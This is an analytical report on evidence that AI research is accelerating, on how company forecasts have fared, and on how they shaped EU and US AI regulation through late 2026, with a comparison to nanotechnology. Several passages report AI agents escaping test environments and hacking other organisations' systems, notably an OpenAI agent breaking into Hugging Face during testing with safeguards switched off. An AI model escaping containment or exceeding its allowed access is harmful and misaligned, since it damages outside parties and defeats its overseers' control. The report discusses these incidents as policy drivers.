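Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of data as in the two before, with the change coming around April 2024. In a separate analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The acceleration seemed to come from "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

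METR found signs of a further acceleration at Anthropic after its staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. On Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

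This result is quite uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and real work is often messier. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see.

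If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has several steps:

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently researchers use that power. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times.
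2. Researchers need both labour and computing power for experiments to find these improvements. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour, because the effect of labour grows with its square root. The range is then four to nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on about ten times.

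Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close. But the calculation rests on assumed weights, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool has helped them.

OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence, measurements of how well its models predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki reported that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to narrowing the choice from about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1.

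*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits trend lines to the pretraining loss of the 13 models in OpenAI's record. Loss fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the ratio might differ for other kinds of text.

The break may have a cause other than AI-assisted research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research all at once. On that account, much of the jump is catching up and will not continue. Capability measures also don't show the same break. METR's note of 5 December 2026 offers the hypothesis that models may differ in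 how well they use additional output. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likes loss as a research tool but writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model could therefore improve a great deal with no change in loss.

The results in mathematics are less ambiguous. In 2026 AI disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Ord was impressed that the AI had connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. An OpenAI model then solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Pachocki says OpenAI's models started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics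 at a loss of about 0.76.

These results support Amodei's two-year forecast for research, at least in one field. They would not satisfy Hassabis, who wants AI to come up with important conjectures of its own and considers that much harder than proving existing ones. Ord similarly says that someone still has to pick the interesting questions out of an endless supply of dull ones. He also expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with a leading model, so models can evidently excel at tasks with checkable answers and still make frequent mistakes elsewhere.

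### Have jobs and revenue followed?

The deadline for Amodei's forecast about software developers is January 2027, and the forecast will probably fail even though AI writes most of the code at his company. Developers also decide what to build, judge whether it works and are responsible for it when it breaks. At OpenAI, where one would expect automation to be furthest along, people still set the research priorities and choose which results to pursue. Amodei's forecast about code was correct, but it would have badly misled anyone who treated it as a forecast about jobs.

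Revenue gives a rough idea of how much customers value AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold each year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

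Revenue is also a poor measure of what the economy gains, because a firm may gain much more or much less from AI than it spends on it. The consulting firm Cognizant estimated that existing AI could add about $4.5 trillion of labour productivity in the United States. Its chief executive told Kahn that most businesses had not yet done the reorganising and retraining this would require. Cognizant sells help with such changes, but it is right to distinguish potential gains from actual ones.

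Ord gives a reason why the delay might last even if AI became superintelligent. He compares such a system to an extraordinarily bright graduate, who would be the best candidate for any entry-level job but a poor choice to run Apple. Senior jobs require relationships, knowledge of the particular company and experience of events that happen after the system is trained, which no amount of training in a data centre can supply. He thinks the gap between superintelligence and senior-level skill could be from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Pooling the experience of many copies might shorten it.

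### Which kinds of forecast have held up?

The companies have done best when predicting their own technical milestones about a year ahead. Their staff can see unreleased models and decide what to work on. The forecasts about code and the research intern are both of this type, but two examples are not many, and OpenAI graded one of them itself.

Forecasts that relied on general caution about new technology have mostly been too late, at least where AI can check its own answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming. Forecasts built on a detailed story of rapid change, such as *AI 2027*, have tended to be too early. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes a milder example in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen fairly good arguments that by August 2025 models might complete software tasks that take a person eight hours about half of the time. Instead, he found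 that the length of task models could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 210 days historically, which is roughly 50% faster but without large jumps.

AI companies have no track record in forecasting AGI itself, because no company's firm deadline for it has passed. Their success with short-term technical forecasts gives some reason to take the longer ones seriously, but a company can be right about next year's coding tools without knowing how many breakthroughs AGI still requires. The predictions about jobs are even weaker, since they depend on employers and customers whom AI companies do not control.

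### What the speakers stand to gain

A company that sounds close to AGI can attract patient investors, ambitious recruits and political attention, much as the promoters of nanotechnology did. The old AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to say that AGI had arrived, and gave Microsoft one to disagree.

A company can also have reasons to understate how close it is to AGI. If its safety policy sets a threshold, crossing it may mean expensive precautions and unwelcome attention from officials. The company may also want to protect secrets. Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated before publishing its loss record because competitors could see from the figures where it stood.

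In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a factor of two was also part of the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered more than it otherwise would.

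METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, in the filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. The filing may be more reliable than a remark at Davos, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, but they can also read the warning as a sign that the product is improving very quickly.

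Amodei made bold predictions on stage, but his company's official measurements were cautious, so government officials cannot correct for bias by adding a few years to every company date. The critics and independent forecasters also have interests, including reputations that depend on being right.

AI companies' spending is harder to fake than their statements, but it is difficult to interpret. The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or over $130,000 in a working year, and the top tenth of users each use more than $7,000 a day. This is strong evidence that the company finds its agents useful today. Kokotajlo cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote around half of their computing power to AI research and development, which suggests they expect further large improvements. The enormous sums going into data centres are weaker evidence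 of when the companies expect AGI, because the buildings could pay for themselves even if AGI never came, provided demand for ordinary AI kept growing.

Christiano argues that the companies' security is too weak to stop a thief from stealing a superintelligent system or the methods for building one. A company certain it would have such a system within a year would presumably spend heavily to protect it. The weak security could mean that the companies' leaders privately doubt their own forecasts, but they may also believe them and fear that stopping to improve security would let a competitor build the system first.

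## How have these forecasts affected AI regulation so far?

Documents show how a forecast from AI companies reached the head of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She had been more careful that February, when she said only that "some expect" such AI within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

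The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed an information request to find the source of the claim. The Commission eventually supplied its sources. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) lists them as statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. In November, 73 scientists signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures. The signatories wrote that the executives' claims were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science".

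A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year. Progress had outpaced older forecasts, the spokesperson said, so plans should allow for different scenarios, as RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports. An earlier LessWrong post, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, had defended the speech in a similar way. It took the speech as a sign that von der Leyen now expected faster progress in general, and considered "approaching human level" a reasonable description.

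The Commission's reply fits the argument of von der Leyen's speech better than it fits the speech's wording. She was asking for a more flexible budget. Officials had allocated 90% of the current one in advance, and less than 4% was available for surprises. AI was one of her examples of a surprise, along with storms and floods. This argument depends only on the future being uncertain, so it would have worked just as well if she had said 2035. When the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, she called it "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already strained the current budget, so the AI forecast probably made little difference to the proposal.

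The scientists had a good point about the sources, though. The 2050 date is close to what surveys of AI researchers used to give, while the new date came from three company heads, so some of the apparent 24-year shift may come from asking different people. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025), published two months before the speech, describes a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question was not about dates, but the result shows that "we expect" overstated the agreement among experts. That part of the claim was hype, even though AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made the forecast itself look better than its critics allowed.

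Two of those critics think such forecasts have already affected policy. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote a plan in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years, and to a generative AI project for the Commission that will cost about €7 million over three years. None of these examples is a safety rule. The quotation shows that talk of AGI has entered official plans, but it is weaker evidence that AGI forecasts caused the spending, because ordinary AI also needs data centres.

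### The EU AI Act

Forecasts of AGI had little to do with the timing of the EU's main AI law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after publishing a white paper on the risks of AI in February 2020. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and set duties for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to check their data, keep records and make sure people could oversee the systems.

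The 2021 proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National governments began drafting some later that year. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament added stricter rules, and negotiators agreed on a combined version in December 2023. Successive drafts provide fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT, which millions of people were using, led legislators to support stricter rules, although the governments' earlier work shows that it was not the only cause. The strictest duties apply to models that developers trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, so legislators did not have to decide when AGI would arrive.

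The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two days before these powers took effect, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was setting up a team of 38 people. Recent incidents may have influenced the size of the team, but they cannot explain when the powers took effect, because legislators had fixed that date two years earlier.

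The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Most were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and legislators later moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The main official reason was that technical standards were not ready. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a regulator may later disagree.

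Missing standards were a real problem, and the Commission's first version of the delay tied the starting date to their completion. But the standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them, though at more cost and with less certainty. There was also a political campaign for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, arguing that complex rules were hurting Europe's competitiveness. The Commission then loosened other parts of the law in the same package as the delay. Campaigners complained in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that the changes went far beyond the "technical changes" the Commission was supposed to make. The late standards explain some delay well, but worry about competitiveness better explains why the Commission reopened the law at all.

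Von der Leyen expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, then proposed postponing AI rules due that year. The two positions do not quite conflict, because the postponed duties cover uses such as hiring software, and the duties for the most advanced models stayed on schedule.

The Commission may soon use its new powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, and the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models. In this case, there is strong evidence that incidents prompted the planned investigations. It is less clear whether the law covers those incidents, because it exempts some research and testing that companies do before they put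 a model on the market.

### American states go first

The United States moved in the other direction in early 2025, when President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's order on AI risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the new strategy as an effort to win the global AI race, particularly against China, partly by removing rules that officials considered burdensome. Political competition was the main cause, as the administration stated in its policy documents.

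In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly called this "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. His argument relied on a forecast that AI might transform the world within a few years, which would make a ten-year freeze riskier. Some members of Congress were starting to think similarly. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a House hearing during the dispute at which Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe".

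The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July. Forecasts of AGI were probably not the main reason, because many opponents wanted to protect existing state laws, such as those on children's safety and the copying of musicians' voices. Supporters failed again that December, when they tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot repeal them by itself. Senator Ted Cruz and others argued that companies could not work with a different set of rules in every state.

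States continued to pass AI laws. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing her legislature's bill with California's wording. She then signed a law based largely on that wording. Illinois followed in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

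California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The law that followed drew on their report, which relied more on tests of existing models and the history of other industries, including tobacco, than on predictions of when AGI will arrive. The measured capabilities of AI models are therefore the best-documented cause of the law, although the lack of a federal law also gave states a reason to act.

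### A dangerous capability, then an accident

The US federal government became more active in 2026, once a model could do something officials considered dangerous. Anthropic and its partners said that a model called Mythos could search huge amounts of code by itself, find unknown security flaws and combine them into an attack. In June, US authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Because the authorities cited national security, measured capability is a well-supported cause of the restriction, although the main evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic and its partners.

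A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the Commission took the episode as further proof that Europe needed more technology of its own, Euronews (2026) reported. Von der Leyen nonetheless praised the American efforts to make companies act responsibly. "We test planes before flying them," she told G7 leaders, Reuters reported.

At the start of June, Trump also signed an order that set up voluntary government evaluations of new models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules the next day. In the same week, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that, according to ArcaMax, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

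An accident followed in July, while OpenAI was testing two models with some safeguards deliberately switched off. An agent using the models broke out of the test environment and into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. That same day, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a testing framework for advanced models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of their bill, the FRONTIER Act, two days later.

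The dates are too close for the accident to have produced both bills. Obernolte and Trahan had been revising their text since June, and Warner's staff are unlikely to have written a bill in the hours after OpenAI's announcement. The accident probably drew more attention to the bills. It had a clearer effect in September, when Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI specifically because of the hacking.

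### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte said that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that regulation had to keep pace without undermining American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. His reasons included the pace of AI and competition between companies, countries and levels of government, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

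The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no forecast of AGI. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending have further duties. The Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping its developer's control.

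An official can check computing power, revenue and spending without predicting anything, but the bill's safety standard requires a prediction. A company's precautions are acceptable if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. A developer that expected its model to cure a major disease could count that benefit against the chance of a disaster. The bill therefore gives companies a legal reason to make large promises, and evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give those promises.

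By then, the sponsors had narrowed the bill's override of state law to the catastrophic risks it covers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases. This change came from ordinary negotiation with critics and did not require anyone to change their mind about AGI.

The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) marked only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted, of the bills it followed. That act deals with intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress had also put rules on military uses of AI in the December 2025 defence act. Neither law concerned the dangers of future models in general.

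### The companies ask for rules

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, relied on a forecast, since AI had not yet taken over AI research. But it appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the July break-in, so the letter's effect is hard to separate from the accident's.

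In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow its most advanced work and for more government oversight. The response in Congress was mixed. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, asked whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown", and mentioned agents that had escaped their developers' control and progress faster than even AI companies had expected. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with the companies. The companies also disagreed about the details. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks on a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic worried that the result would let the industry police itself.

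Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) attributes some of the wider inaction to Congress's trouble passing much of anything. Two senators described a Congress that does not act on forecasts, whether or not it believes them. Rick Scott pointed out that it had not passed a budget. Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." His own bill had been waiting since July.

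Two weeks later, the president signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. The administration still opposed new federal rules. In October it set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to lead its work on AI. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

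The order of events suggests that the September warnings helped produce the Accord. But the midterm elections were five weeks away, polls showed that voters were worried about AI, and the summer's accidents were still in the news. Each of these would also explain why the White House wanted an agreement, and there is little public evidence to show which explanation is right.

### How the same forecast supports opposite policies

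People who expect very powerful AI within a few years can use that forecast to argue for or against regulation. Schiff reasoned that if AGI is close, Congress has little time to make companies safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried more about China. In *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), he said that the United States must not lose its lead, and that Chinese models might be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but without guardrails. In his view, falling behind is more dangerous the more AI matters. Both arguments are stronger if powerful AI is closer, so the timing alone can't show which is right. That also depends on how much a given rule would slow American companies and whether China would slow down too.

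When an interviewer asked Bessent about executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." This is a fair challenge to companies that describe their own products as dangerous, but it does not address their fear of losing to a competitor if they slow down alone. Bessent was still open to some government action, and was planning to propose that the US and China warn each other about serious AI incidents.

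A company can also use the same urgency to ask for rules that limit the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had shown members of Congress. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the danger met a high threshold, similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Anthropic called these "sensible policies", but a critic could reasonably reply that they would also protect the company from stricter ones.

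### Forecasts enter the bills

Forecasts had a more direct effect in November 2026. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic appeared in the same week as the midterms, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a sudden fear that AI systems might be able to train more powerful successors without human help, perhaps by the following summer. Some people working on AI safety had given up on legislation because they thought it would come too late. Hashim and colleagues used the same forecast to argue for acting quickly, especially in the states.

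On 18 November, California published a report commissioned by Newsom that recommended giving the state power to cap this kind of self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations in January. A day after the report came out, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that added self-improving AI to its list of catastrophic risks. Forecasts clearly affected the content of both documents, but METR's report had been out for only about two weeks, so it is unlikely to have prompted either one.

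On the day of Trahan's release, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a third approach, the SAFE AI Act. The reasons they gave were mostly things that had already happened. Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer mentioned both recent incidents and the growing number of experts giving warnings. Jacobs led with the accidents, which are easier to explain to voters and harder to dispute than forecasts, though politicians do not always give their real reasons.

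Schiff introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
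| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Outlined on 19 November; the July version is in committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a model's release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |

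The limit on growth in the SAFE AI Act is the clearest example of a forecast leading to a proposed legal power. Regulators could require a company to keep "meaningful human oversight" of its research, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research before anyone had achieved it. The MONITOR Act is based more on current practice. Hashim and colleagues say it would formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to releasing models.

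None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### How long the rules have taken

Calculating a regulatory lag requires choosing a first official warning. Reasonable choices are the European Commission's white paper of February 2020 for high-risk uses and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 for advanced general-purpose models. In the declaration, the US, the EU and more than two dozen other governments warned of possible "catastrophic" harm.

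| Rule | First official warning | In effect | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | November 2023 | August 2025 | 1 year 9 months |
| EU, power to enforce those duties | November 2023 | August 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| California, advanced models | November 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 2 months |
| New York, advanced models | November 2023 | January 2027 | 3 years 2 months |
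| US, federal law on advanced models | November 2023 | None yet | 3 years 1 month so far |
| EU, most high-risk uses | February 2020 | December 2027 | 7 years 9 months |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | February 2020 | August 2028 | 8 years 5 months |

The EU's short lag for general-purpose models is partly luck. The EU was already negotiating an AI bill when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could add to that bill instead of starting a new one. They had drafted much of the addition before the Bletchley Declaration. The lag would be longer if it were measured from an earlier warning.

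The longest delays are in rules for harms that already exist, such as biased hiring software. These delays are weak evidence that worry about AGI pushed present harms aside, because missing standards and pressure from industry are enough to explain them. The duties for high-risk systems also cover many more companies than the rules for advanced models, which apply to a handful of developers, so more firms had a reason to lobby for delay.

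The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law as early as January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. Altman's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If either date is right, the emergency power would be the main federal protection when such a system arrived.

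## How far does the comparison with nanotechnology hold?

Rules for advanced AI models have come sooner than rules for nanomaterials did, so AI is not simply repeating nanotechnology's history. Several people have compared the two technologies in print, some treating nanotechnology as an example to follow and others as a warning.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

The most detailed comparison is Klaessig's from 2021, which includes biotechnology as a check. He follows each technology along a "trajectory", the path from a research programme to a product in use. Different people judge the technology at each stage. Funders hear the first promises, patent examiners ask what is new, regulators ask whether a product is safe, and customers decide whether to buy it. A vague promise that impressed funders can cause problems years later for regulators who have to take it literally, as the EPA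 found with "unique phenomena".

Klaessig then projects a trajectory for AI and rates it as "like" or "unlike" the two older technologies:

| Point of comparison | AI and nanotechnology | AI and biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Like | Like |
| Promissory claims | Like | Unlike |
| Sources of invention and history | Unlike | Like |
| Evaluated as a process or technique | Unlike | Like |
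| Evaluated as products | Like | Like |
| Receptiveness of regulators | Unlike | Unlike |
| Creating new markets | Like | Unlike |

AI matches each older technology on four points out of seven, so the table gives no reason to prefer nanotechnology as a guide. The rating for promissory claims is the most interesting. Biotechnologists used biological methods to get biological results, and regulators trained in biology could judge both. Nanotechnology's promoters promised that materials science would produce results in medicine, energy and computing. AI developers similarly promise that software will produce results in fields such as driving and toxicology, and few officials understand both the software and the field.

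The ratings are Klaessig's own judgements, and they are not quite consistent. In his table he lists biotechnology as a precedent for evaluating AI as a process, but in one passage of his conclusion he writes that neither technology is. He was also writing before ChatGPT, and his main example was the driverless car, which has one job and a familiar measure of failure, the accident rate. He points out that regulators already have criteria for computer models that predict toxicity. The OECD asks for a defined result, a clear algorithm, a defined range of uses, evidence of accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined range of uses to test.

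Andrew Maynard, the former government researcher, and Sean Dudley gave a more favourable account of nanotechnology in a 2023 article for The Conversation. They argued that nanotechnology "got it right" by bringing campaigners, social scientists and the public into discussions with researchers and companies, which produced partnerships and standards that helped the field to thrive. They found AI policy more exclusive, because the White House was mainly consulting company heads and the Senate was mainly hearing from technical experts.

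Maynard and Dudley may be right about public trust, which was a serious concern after the backlash against genetically modified crops. But Maynard helped to lead the work he is praising, and a thriving industry is weak evidence that safety policy worked. The EPA did not learn from the consultation what companies were making, and binding rules still took more than a decade. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), an unnamed Greenpeace campaigner who worked on nanotechnology regrets worrying about the "ology" before working out which dangers were real, and says, "We probably lost ten years because of this."

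Microsoft reached a similar view after asking experts to study how eight other fields test for danger. Jennifer Dionne covered nanoscience, whose products range from catalysts and batteries to drug delivery, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Microsoft's summary of the same title concludes from the nanoscience and genome-editing studies that officials struggle to set limits on risk in the abstract, and can judge a risk better once they know how people will use the technology.

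This is good advice for nanoscale silver, which poses different risks in a sock than in a river. It is also convenient for Microsoft, because rules about uses fall partly on its customers, although the company says developers should test models too. The advice works less well for AI models that can cause harm before customers use them. OpenAI's July break-in happened during an internal test, so a regulator waiting to see how customers used the models would have missed the danger.

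### Testing the likeness point by point

| Question | Nanotechnology in the 2000s | AI in late 2026 | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone shown that it works? | Nanoparticles, yes; assemblers, no | Current models, yes; AGI, no | Partial |
| Can outsiders measure progress? | Sales depended on definitions, and no scale led to an assembler | Many tests of ability, but no agreed test of AGI | Weak |
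| Who pays? | Governments paid for much of the research | Mostly private investors and companies | Weak |
| How many producers are there? | Hundreds of firms, many of them small | A handful of leading developers, with many firms using their models | Weak |
| Does a regulator check products before sale? | Drugs and new chemicals, yes; most other products, no | Some regulated uses, such as medical devices; most models, no | Strong |
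| Can people reverse the harm? | They can withdraw a product but not undo lung disease | They can switch off a hosted model but not recall a copied one | Fairly strong |
| How fast does it move compared with lead times? | Test methods took a decade, but materials changed slowly | Models can change within months, and standards take years | Weak |

A government's influence over a technology depends partly on who funds it. Roco (2023) puts American public spending on nanotechnology research at about $40 billion by 2023. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* estimates that investment in AI, which is mostly private, is at least ten times that amount. An agency that pays for research can attach safety conditions to its grants and wait decades for results. AI investors are less likely to wait that long, which puts pressure on companies to release products.

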